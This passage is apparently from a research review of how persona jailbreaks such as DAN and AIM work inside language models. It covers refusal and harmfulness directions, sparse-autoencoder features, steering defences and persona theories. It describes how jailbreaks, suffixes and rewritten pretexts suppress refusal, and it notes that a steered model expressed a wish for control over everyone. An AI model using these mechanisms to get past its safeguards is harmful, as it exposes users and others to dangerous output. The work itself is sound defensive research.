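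Neither explanation describes what changes inside the model. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues identified the refusal direction, which researchers could then measure. Removing this single direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues also studied optimised suffixes, strings that a search program adds to a request to make the model comply. These suffixes suppressed the refusal direction and drew attention away from the request in some of the attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention component) that contribute to refusal.

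Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, found a similar shift for three automated attacks. They calculated the average activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and measured where jailbreaks fell along the line between the two. On Llama 2 7B, the original harmful requests were 85.0 units from the harmless average, failed suffix attacks were 72.6, and successful ones were 45.5. Successful attacks therefore seemed to work by making harmful prompts resemble harmless ones inside the model.

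None of the three attacks was a handwritten persona prompt. A single line between harmful and harmless prompts also cannot show whether the model no longer recognises the harm or still recognises it but no longer refuses.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that some jailbreaks weaken refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, as Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *HARC*. They separated harmfulness from refusal by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts at two positions. The difference at the last token of the user's request gives a direction for harmfulness, and the difference at the chat markers after the request gives the refusal direction.

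Chua and colleagues used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to build a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. At layer 27, successful DAN prompts activated the harmfulness direction but suppressed the refusal direction. Plain harmful requests activated both, and harmless ones activated neither.

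The refusal signal returned once the model had started to answer. In the first 32 tokens of its responses to DAN prompts, both directions were about as active as in its responses to plain harmful requests. Chua and colleagues conclude that the signal returns too late to change the answer. The format of DAN prompts may partly explain the return, since many ask for an answer from ChatGPT before one from DAN, and the first answer may well be a refusal. Automatically rewritten prompts without this format showed the same pattern, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

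These measurements cover only successful jailbreaks, so they do not show whether failed DAN prompts leave the refusal signal intact. In Chowdhury and colleagues' tests of professional roles, the difference between harmful and harmless requests just before the answer was smaller in successful jailbreaks than in failed ones. At the request itself, successful jailbreaks kept 75% to 80% of that difference, so the model still largely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

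When the researchers added the missing difference back into the activations at the markers just before the answer, the model refused up to 100% of the requests it had been answering. This is strong evidence that the weakened signal matters, although they built and tested the correction on the same requests. A possible confound is that most of the models received a system message telling them to be helpful with the plain requests but not with the role-play prompts. However, Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern.

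The persona accounted for only part of the effect. Chowdhury and colleagues divided each prompt into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested every combination. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions increased harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average. Adding the persona to both increased it by another 12.4 points. These personas had respectable jobs, and an amoral persona may have a larger effect, as Yu and colleagues' test of AIM suggests.

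### A separate persona direction

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that strengthening refusal only partly works against DAN prompts, which suggests that these prompts do more than suppress refusal. Their main model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. It keeps a running summary of earlier tokens and updates it with each new one, rather than using attention to look back at them.

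They first tried a defence that adds the refusal direction throughout the answer whenever a detector classifies the prompt as harmful. They tested it on three kinds of jailbreak, with 200 harmful requests for each.

| Jailbreak | Attack success, no defence | With refusal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Dictating how the answer begins | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Fictional pretext | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| DAN-type role play | 81.5% | 30.0% |

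DAN-type role play was the least successful of the three without the defence and the most successful with it. With refusal strengthened, 169 of the 200 responses to role-play prompts began with a disclaimer, compared with 13 before. At least 28 of those 169 then helped anyway, which may explain why the defence worked less well against role play. Bosco and Srinivasan think this happens because the persona description stays in the prompt and pulls the model back into character as it writes.

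They therefore looked for the persona's own direction, which is the average change that the role-play prompt makes to the activations on a harmful request. Its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was −0.30, so for every 10 units that activations move along the persona direction, they move 3 units backwards along the refusal direction. Most of the persona's effect is thus at right angles to the refusal direction, and strengthening refusal does not remove that part.

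The next experiment changed each direction separately, then both together, at a single layer. Bosco and Srinivasan ran a similar test on the transformer Mistral-7B, using a jailbreak with an amoral, Machiavellian persona like AIM's. The table shows how often the jailbreaks succeeded.

| Intervention | Falcon-Mamba, DAN-type prompt | Mistral, AIM-type prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
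| Suppress the persona direction | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

In Falcon-Mamba, suppressing the persona lowered the jailbreak success rate by 2 percentage points, and strengthening refusal lowered it by 43.5. Doing both lowered it by 64 points, more than the 45.5 expected if the two effects added up. The interaction was much larger in Mistral, where the separate effects add up to 21 points but doing both lowered the success rate by 92.

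This comes close to the suppression test that is missing for GPT-4o. Suppressing the persona by itself made almost no difference to refusal, which fits the finding that artificially activating the toxic persona feature (#10) barely increased GPT-4o's compliance with harmful requests. In Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments, the persona direction mattered mainly after something else had strengthened refusal.

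Chowdhury and colleagues got a similar result with their professional roles. They shifted the activations just before the answer to cancel the average effect of the persona text. Harmful compliance fell by 16.1 percentage points in Gemma and 3.7 in Llama, and hardly changed in two Qwen models. In prompts without a persona, cancelling the effect of the scenario lowered harmful compliance by 13.2 to 71.7 points. This edit also raised Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests by 87.4 points, which means much of its effect was indiscriminate.

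Because Bosco and Srinivasan's persona direction is a difference in means, it may reflect the prompt's length and format as well as the character. None of their four conditions suppresses a random direction while strengthening refusal, so they do not show whether the combination's effect depends on the persona direction in particular.

The combined defence was also unreliable across models. On Mistral, strengthening refusal alone raised the success rate of DAN-type role play from 63.5% to 78.0%. In a separate test, the combination lowered the rate only from 86.0% to 51.0%. The combination also failed on RWKV-6, a recurrent model, and on Zamba2, which combines attention with a state-space design.

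### Why the sign differs in transformers

Bosco and Srinivasan found a positive similarity between the persona and refusal directions in Llama and Mistral, compared with −0.30 in Falcon-Mamba. Most of this contrast comes from where in the model they measured the similarity. For Falcon-Mamba, they measured what a layer is about to add to the residual stream, while for Llama and Mistral they measured the running total in the stream. When they measured what the attention component adds in the transformers, the similarity was close to zero.

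| Model and prompt | Residual stream | New contribution of a layer |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, DAN-type | – | −0.30 |
| Mistral, DAN-type | +0.74 | −0.11 |
| Mistral, AIM-type | +0.76 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DAN-type | +0.52 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIM-type | +0.55 | +0.17 |

Bosco and Srinivasan also report +0.65 for Llama's residual stream with the DAN-type prompt. Both figures are far from the value at the attention output. The architectures still differ somewhat, since neither transformer reaches −0.30.

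One possible reason for the positive values is that models encode harm and refusal separately. Bosco and Srinivasan's refusal direction is the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so it may partly represent harmfulness. A description of an amoral AI could strengthen that part even while it weakens refusal. They did not separate harmfulness from refusal, so this explanation is untested.

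The similarity affects whether the combined defence can work. Let r be the refusal direction and p the persona direction, both of length one, with cosine similarity c. If researchers add r and then remove everything along p, what is left is r − cp. Its projection onto r is:

(r − cp) · r = 1 − c²

For the AIM-type prompt in Mistral, c is 0.76 in the residual stream, where only 42% of the added refusal survives, and −0.02 at the attention output, where almost all of it survives. This helps explain why the combination lowered attack success to 5.0% at the attention output but left it at 100% in the residual stream. Broken output may also have contributed. In Falcon-Mamba, steering with a direction from the residual stream often produced broken, repetitive text, which the judge model counted as compliance.

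### Features that become less active

A single persona direction combines many changes, which SAEs can separate into individual features. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared harmful requests on their own with the same requests inside a jailbreak. They averaged each feature's activity over the tokens of the request only, then selected the features that changed most consistently across 2,020 pairs.

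In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all the top 25 features were less active inside the jailbreak, and only six were active there at all. Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the plain request activates, rather than by introducing new ones.

Their results combine all types of jailbreak, but most of the evidence for this claim comes from personas. Four of the five jailbreaks they used to select features ask for a persona: one is AIM, one is an evil confidant, and two are an uncensored "developer mode". The fifth asks for an encyclopedia article.

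The finding does not conflict with the evidence that persona prompts activate features such as #10, which distinguished persona jailbreaks from other prompts in the same dataset with an AUROC of 0.93. Wang and colleagues took the feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, including the character description, which Assogba and colleagues left out. Assogba and colleagues also discarded features that changed in more than 95% of pairs, to remove effects of the jailbreaks' shared style. Their results would therefore exclude a feature that became more active on the request in nearly every jailbreak.

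It is also unclear whether the 25 features have much to do with safety. The top one responds to text about legal limits on speech, but others respond to musicians, healthy drinks or Java code. The top dozen had almost the same average activity on plain requests, between 10.8 and 11.9, which would be surprising if each responded to a different subject. Some may respond to how close the request is to the start of the prompt, and a long persona description moves it further away. Replacing the persona description with harmless text of the same length would test this.

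Restoring the features' activity reduced jailbreaks. Assogba and colleagues graded safety from 0 to 100 and measured side effects on knowledge, instruction following and fluency. When they allowed none of these three to fall by more than 10 percentage points, safety rose from 53.3 to 70.4 in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 67.5 to 74.1 in Llama. A simple reminder to behave responsibly raised Llama's score more, to 77.3, with almost no side effects. The highest safety scores came from settings that made the text nearly or completely unreadable.

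The features also helped against jailbreaks that the researchers had not used to select them, including automatically rewritten requests, so persona prompts and rewritten requests may share some internal effects. The main drawback of stronger steering was that the models followed ordinary instructions less well, which fits the older idea that jailbreaks exploit a conflict between obedience and safety.

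### How one feature can suppress another

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, studied how safety features come to be inactive. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what an MLP does to its input. A transcoder feature has an encoder direction e, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction d, which it adds to the residual stream when active. The influence of an earlier feature s on a later feature f is the dot product of the first feature's decoder and the second feature's encoder. If it is negative, activity in s lowers f. The total suppression of f is:

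γ(f) = Σ |influence of s on f| × activity of s

where the sum covers the active features with a sufficiently negative influence. If two such features have influences of −0.5 and −0.2 and activities of 6 and 5, the suppression is 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.

A feature can therefore be inactive either because nothing in the prompt activates it or because other features suppress it. To find important suppressed features, Swain and Dutta multiply three quantities: how strongly refused prompts push the feature towards activity, how strongly other features suppress it, and how often switching it off turns a refusal into compliance.

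Researchers selected 50 candidate features in each of five small open-weight models. Switching off a single feature turned up to 82.5% of refusals into harmful answers. Depending on the model, between 78% and 100% of the candidates had some effect, but a feature counted even if it changed only one answer.

The researchers then used an automated method called PAIR to rewrite refused requests until the model complied. The rewritten prompts asked for the same thing under a pretext such as fiction, technical documentation or education. In Qwen3-8B, the activity of one safety feature fell from 44.1 to 19.9 while its suppression more than tripled. Six of the model's ten top-ranked features likewise became more suppressed and less active.

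In a further test, researchers left the refused prompts unchanged and multiplied the activity of the suppressing features by eight. The safety features' activity fell by 42% on average, and 29% of the refusals became harmful answers. Doing the same to random features in the same layers changed only 5% of the refusals. This is good evidence that suppressing safety features can cause compliance. Reversing the suppression on jailbroken prompts rarely restored refusal, probably because refusal depends on several features.

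These jailbreaks are pretexts, so the results do not show that a persona prompt suppresses the same features. A villain feature such as #10 could suppress safety features the way features for fiction or documentation do. Researchers could test this by measuring how strongly persona features influence safety features, then removing that influence while the model processes a DAN-type prompt.

### Persona, pretext, encoding and suffix

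Chua and colleagues compared DAN directly with two other types of jailbreak. Requests rewritten by PAIR had the opposite effect to DAN, suppressing the harmfulness direction but activating the refusal direction. Requests disguised as program code suppressed both and looked almost like harmless prompts. The table combines these results with the evidence on role play and suffixes.

| Jailbreak | Harm signal at the request | Refusal signal before the answer | Source |
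|---|---|---|---|
| DAN-type persona | High | Low | Chua and colleagues |
| Professional role with a scenario | Mostly preserved | Low | Chowdhury and colleagues |
| Pretext, automatically rewritten | Low | High | Chua and colleagues |
| Encoding as program code | Low | Low | Chua and colleagues |
| Optimised suffix | Not measured separately | Low | Arditi and colleagues |

The professional roles show the same pattern as DAN, although they also give a respectable reason for the request. The rewritten pretexts differ from both. One likely reason is that role-play prompts leave the harmful request intact, while PAIR rewords it and can remove the phrases that make it look harmful. The wording of the request may therefore affect the harm signal more than the presence of a persona does. Putting the same unchanged requests into a DAN prompt and a fictional pretext would separate the effect of the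 wording from that of the persona.

The high refusal signal for rewritten pretexts is hard to explain, because the model complied with these prompts. It contradicts Chua and colleagues' own summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. It also shows that an active refusal direction at one layer does not guarantee a refusal. Swain and Dutta found that the same kind of rewriting made safety features less active. The two results are compatible because, in Qwen3-8B, the features that ranked highest on Swain and Dutta's measure tended to point away from the refusal direction, so they can become less active without lowering the refusal signal.

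How well a defence works depends on the type of jailbreak. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that harmful prompts would activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together. The success rate of PAIR fell from 47.0% to 6.0%, and that of a jailbreak built on nested fictional scenes fell from 24.5% to 1.0%. The success rate of code disguises fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%, probably because they activate neither direction, so the training had little to strengthen.

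This defence should work well against DAN prompts, since the harm signal is already present. After fine-tuning, DAN prompts activated both directions, much as plain harmful requests do. But Chua and colleagues did not include DAN in their main tests, so it is unclear how many more of these prompts the model would refuse. The protection is also easy to remove from an open-weight model, since fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo it.

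## Do the features represent a character?

Several features become active on DAN-like prompts, including GPT-4o's toxic persona feature (#10) and Gemma 3's #16410. Researchers tend to name such features after personas, but a feature could respond to these prompts for at least three reasons:

- **Character.** It stands for a kind of person, such as a villain, whom the model is playing or describing.
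- **Tone.** It stands for abusive or transgressive language, whoever is using it.
- **Recognition.** It responds to text that resembles known jailbreaks, which the model may have met in training because users posted so many of them online.

Any of these could produce a high AUROC on persona jailbreaks, but their predictions differ for other text, such as a courteous villain's dialogue, an abusive email that a user pastes in, or a DAN prompt that someone wants translated.

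### Role play and simulators

The view that the features represent a character draws on *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). The paper starts from a base model, which only continues text. A developer can turn it into a chatbot by placing a hidden description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue before the user's message. The most plausible continuation is then what such an assistant would say. Every later message adds to the description or overrides it, so a user can get the chatbot to play a character that its designers never intended.

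Shanahan and colleagues think comparing the model to an actor is slightly misleading, because an actor knows the part in advance. They borrow another description from the pseudonymous writer Janus, in which the model is a simulator and its characters are simulacra. Many characters are consistent with the conversation at any point, and the model's output reflects a probability distribution over them.

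They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions and finally names the object. If the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it had not chosen one beforehand.

According to this theory, a successful jailbreak shows only that the training text included unpleasant people and that the model can play them. It does not uncover a hidden true self. Shanahan and colleagues write that a base model has no "true authentic voice".

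Shanahan and colleagues' role-play theory is compatible with a single villain feature but does not predict one. They wrote about base models and took no position on whether a model represents its characters explicitly. A model could instead play a villain by combining separate features for threats, insults and selfish aims.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues apply the idea to post-trained models. In their account, pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas, including rival hypotheses about the Assistant: it might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then works as evidence, making personas that would have given that answer more probable. The result is still a distribution, so a prompt can shift it again:

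P(persona | conversation) ∝ P(persona) × P(conversation | persona)

One example is the many-shot jailbreak, a prompt filled with invented exchanges in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests. Suppose a harmless Assistant would comply with such a request 1% of the time and an unrestricted one always would, and that post-training has made the harmless one a million times more likely. Each exchange multiplies the odds of the unrestricted Assistant by 100. After three exchanges the two are equally likely, and after a fourth the unrestricted one is 100 times more likely.

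A DAN prompt could work the same way, except that it describes the character instead of demonstrating it. The theory therefore predicts that a careless character should weaken refusal and a cautious one should strengthen it. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. Qwen2.5-7B answered one DAN-like prompt with a threatening speech in character, but refused when given the persona. This is only moderate support for the theory, because describing a safety monitor comes close to telling the model to refuse.

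Optimised suffixes fit the theory badly, since a string of nonsense is not evidence about anyone's character. Marks and colleagues suggest that these strings exploit bugs in the model, so that it still simulates the Assistant but does so badly. They may be right, but attributing exceptions to bugs makes the theory harder to refute.

### Who disputes it

In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that the theory explains results only after the fact. If training on insecure code had left models harmless, the reader argued, the theory's supporters could have said that most people who write insecure code are merely bad programmers. A co-author replied that the training examples look deliberate, estimating that about a sixth of them add an unrequested command that lets anyone on the computer read, change and run a file. The reader was not persuaded, but admitted that it was harder to explain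 away another result, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began answering as if it were the 19th century.

A different criticism concerns newer models. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a LessWrong post, argues that reasoning models outperform GPT-4.5 with fewer parameters because they do something other than simulate a persona. The post concedes that Claude kept a fairly similar persona after being trained to reason.

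Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. At one extreme, the model has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the model is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, perhaps with a content filter on top. An intermediate view adds a simple router that chooses which persona to play.

If refusal is partly a filter, a jailbreak prompt could get past it without changing the character, and a villain feature could be active without contributing to the harmful answer. Some evidence suggests that refusal does not come entirely from pre-trained characters. Marks and colleagues cite work showing that a small share of features, under 1% in one case, exist only after post-training, and that these often concern refusal. They also warn that features left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret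 than new ones, which would make the evidence look too favourable to their theory.

Philosophers also disagree about what it means for a model to play a persona. *Fictionalism about Personas* contrasts three positions: the model has the persona's mental states, it simulates the persona, or it writes the persona as a fictional character. The paper defends the third and concludes that interpretability researchers should separate properties of the model from properties of its characters. On that view, even a feature that perfectly represented a villain would tell us about the villain in the text and would not show that GPT-4o has a villain's aims.

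### Character or tone

The best evidence that feature #10 represents a tone rather than a character is that it activates on offensive passages supplied by users. A user who pastes in a racist joke and calls it offensive has not asked the model to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues found that one of the web passages that most activates the feature is a news item about the Ernies, Australian awards for the year's most sexist remarks. The journalist is reporting the remarks, and the organiser condemns them.

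The character reading is consistent with this if #10 tracks the people quoted in a text as well as the speaker. But the reading would then imply less about jailbreaks, because high activity on a DAN prompt would mean that the text contains a nasty character, but not necessarily that the model has started to play him.

Wang and colleagues observe that many of their ten features encode something shared by a long stretch of text, and are active even on words with no obvious link to the concept. This is evidence against the idea that the features simply detect rude words. It does not show whether they represent a character or a tone, since a sneering tone also runs through whole passages.

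Steering gives better evidence of whether #10 represents malicious aims or only abusive language. When steered with #10, GPT-4o expressed a malicious wish, unlimited control over everyone's lives, in formal, even polite language. If #10 represented only abusive language, the answer should have contained insults and an ordinary wish. Other steered answers do contain insults, so #10 probably combines malicious aims with abusive language.

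### Have the models simply seen DAN before?

Feature #10 probably does not just recognise jailbreaks. The web passages that activate it most strongly include a conversation between wartime airmen and the news item on the Ernies, neither of which resembles a jailbreak. Recognising jailbreaks also would not explain why the feature makes GPT-4o express a desire for power.

Some features in open-weight models may mostly recognise familiar jailbreak prompts rather than represent a character. Qwen's #108425 is most active on AIM prompts and Llama's #87027 on DAN prompts. Both prompts have been widely copied, and steering with either feature made fewer than 10% of answers misaligned. These results would also fit persona features with weak effects. Testing the features on reworded prompts would help to distinguish the two explanations.

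Danilov and colleagues tested their harmless personas by replacing "You are" with other phrasings and keeping only features that stayed active in at least 40% of samples. For stories, they also gave the model an opening to continue instead of a request to write one. About 60% of the features found only in stories failed this second test, although they had passed the rewording test. Most of the features that seemed to represent storytelling were therefore responding to the request for a story. Wang and colleagues did not report a comparable test for #10, so some of its activity on DAN prompts could also depend on the usual form of the request.

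### Personas that are not evil

Drunk personas and respectable professional roles both weaken refusal, and neither a toxic tone nor familiar text explains why. The idea that the features represent a character easily explains the drunk persona, since a drunk character is careless. It explains the professional roles less well, because most of the effect of those prompts came from the scenario.

Harmless personas also do more than make models refuse less. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with assigned personas at first answered more of the harmful requests and refused more of the harmless ones than models without a persona. A model that had only lost its ability to refuse would not refuse more harmless requests. As the conversations went on, the models refused more of the harmful requests and moved back towards their normal behaviour.

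None of this evidence comes from measuring feature #10. If that feature represents a villain, it should stay inactive when a model plays a drunk or an academic, so the loss of refusal in those cases must come from something else. Even if the character reading is right about what #10 means, it may explain little about why most personas work.

A persona may also be a mix of features rather than simply a character or a tone. Danilov and colleagues sorted Gemma 3 4B's features by what steering with them did. Tone features, which make the writing childlike or gritty, numbered 5 at an early layer, 48 at a middle layer and 36 at a later one. Concept features, which bring in a subject such as animals or teaching, numbered 2, 24 and 42 at the same layers. The dog and English teacher personas combined both kinds with features they shared with the Assistant.

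*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) provides similar evidence for the evil trait. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models. The features most similar to the evil vector included ones for the boundaries of role play (cosine similarity 0.257) and for confrontational or manipulative dialogue (0.232). The best match for any of the traits was 0.380, so that feature accounts for only about 14% (0.380²) of the vector's squared length. "Evil" in this model seems to be a mixture of violence, manipulation and adversarial prompting, along with a feature for dramatic prose that the hallucinating persona shares.

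### Objections to sparse autoencoders

Much of this argument assumes that each SAE feature corresponds to one concept, which the training objective does not guarantee. Suppose villains in the training text nearly always insult people. Separate features for villainy (direction v) and insults (direction u) would use two of the 64 features that GPT-4o's SAE may use on each token, while a single feature with the direction v + u would use one. Training therefore favours merging concepts that occur together, as character and tone do. A larger dictionary can instead split one concept into several narrow features, as may have happened with GPT-4o's related sarcasm features.

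Wang and colleagues reply in effect that the dictionary was good enough for their purpose, because the same features kept appearing across different fine-tuned models and immediately gave them ideas for experiments. That is a fair defence of #10 as a useful direction, but it does not show that #10 has a single meaning. Showing that would require training SAEs of several sizes and checking whether the feature still appears.

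Labels are another weak point. Wang and colleagues interpreted their features partly by hand and partly with descriptions from OpenAI's o3, and a model shown a feature's strongest passages can easily produce a neat label that fits the rest badly. Danilov and colleagues reduced this risk by labelling features according to their effects. They kept a feature only if the judge model saw its effect in at least 10 of 12 answers in two or more groups of tests, then inspected the judge's findings themselves. But judging by effects introduces a problem of its own, because the steering has to be strong enough to see. Their formula was

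h′ = h + α · m · d

where m is the feature's highest activity anywhere in their data and α is 2 or −2. Every steered activation therefore received a push twice as large as any text had produced, and a model may behave in ways there that it never would in ordinary use.

Removing a feature is a gentler test because it sets the feature's activity to zero, which is its value on most text. If the current activity is z and the feature's direction is d, this means subtracting z · d. The remaining combination of features could still be unusual, so the test needs a control that removes a random feature of similar activity.

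Some critics doubt that SAEs are worth the trouble when simpler methods may do as well. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, would probably detect persona jailbreaks at least as accurately as #10 if trained on jailbreak labels, though Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. But the probe's success would show only that the information is present somewhere. The score of 0.96 for #10 is more informative about what the feature means, because they picked it for its effect on misalignment, without using jailbreak labels.

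Assogba and colleagues compared steering with selected SAE features to steering with an ordinary difference in means on four models. The SAE version gave better trade-offs between safety and usefulness on all four. It also preserved knowledge, instruction following and fluency better in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. This is good evidence that SAEs can improve steering. It is weaker evidence that the individual features are meaningful, because at fixed settings the intervention amounts to adding a single vector v to the model's activation h. The SAE helped choose v, and effective defence often took tens or hundreds of features. On three of the models, a fine-tuning method that used more training data reached higher peak safety.

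### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test would vary the character while keeping everything else as constant as possible. Researchers would write prompts of equal length and similar layout, in wording unlike any known jailbreak, and attach the same harmful requests to each. They would measure the feature just before the answer begins, when it is more likely to reflect the character about to speak than one the prompt mentions. The table shows what each interpretation predicts for a feature like #10.

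| Prompt | Villainous character | Toxic tone | Known jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless character | Low | Low | Low |
| Polite character without rules | Low | Low | Low |
| Courteous but evil character | High | Low | Low |
| Abusive message the user wants help answering | Low | High | Low |
| Famous but polite jailbreak, quoted for translation | Low | Low | High |

High activity for the polite character without rules would suggest a fourth interpretation, that the features represent freedom from restrictions, which is closer to what DAN's author intended. Mixed results are quite possible, and the effect sizes would show how much each interpretation contributes.

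The researchers would then repeat the jailbreaks with the feature set to zero, and again with a random feature set to zero. If only the first restored refusals, the feature would be helping the jailbreak. If the villain merely became politer while still complying, it would control the performance and not the compliance. Detecting a fall in compliance from 80% to 70%, with the usual 80% chance of success, takes about

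7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

independent answers per condition. The design should also include runs that strengthen refusal at the same time, because Bosco and Srinivasan found that suppressing a persona direction made little difference without this.

Several studies have partly tested whether the features represent a character. Bosco and Srinivasan suppressed a persona direction during real role-play jailbreaks, but they computed the direction as a difference in means and had no random control. Chowdhury and colleagues matched their prompts closely, but they varied the request rather than the persona's morality. Lu and colleagues used angel and demon personas, which differed in morality, but they did not match the wording or remove a feature. Su and colleagues found that answers further along the evil vector expressed more evil, but they used a model they had trained to turn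 evil on cue.

Zhong and Li steered Llama towards a compliant persona, which cut its refusal rate on 313 prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought the rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. Adding the refusal direction in early layers did not restore refusals, and adding it in late layers restored them only partly, which suggests that the persona acts after the model has computed its refusal signal.

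However, Zhong and Li put the persona there by steering, and removing a direction is bound to undo much of what adding it did. If both happen at the same layer, the steering cancels exactly:

(h + αd̂) − ((h + αd̂) · d̂)d̂ = h − (h · d̂)d̂

The right-hand side no longer contains the strength α. A written persona prompt changes the activations in many directions at once, so removing one of them might restore far fewer refusals. None of these studies both compares matched personas that differ in morality and removes a single SAE feature during the jailbreak.
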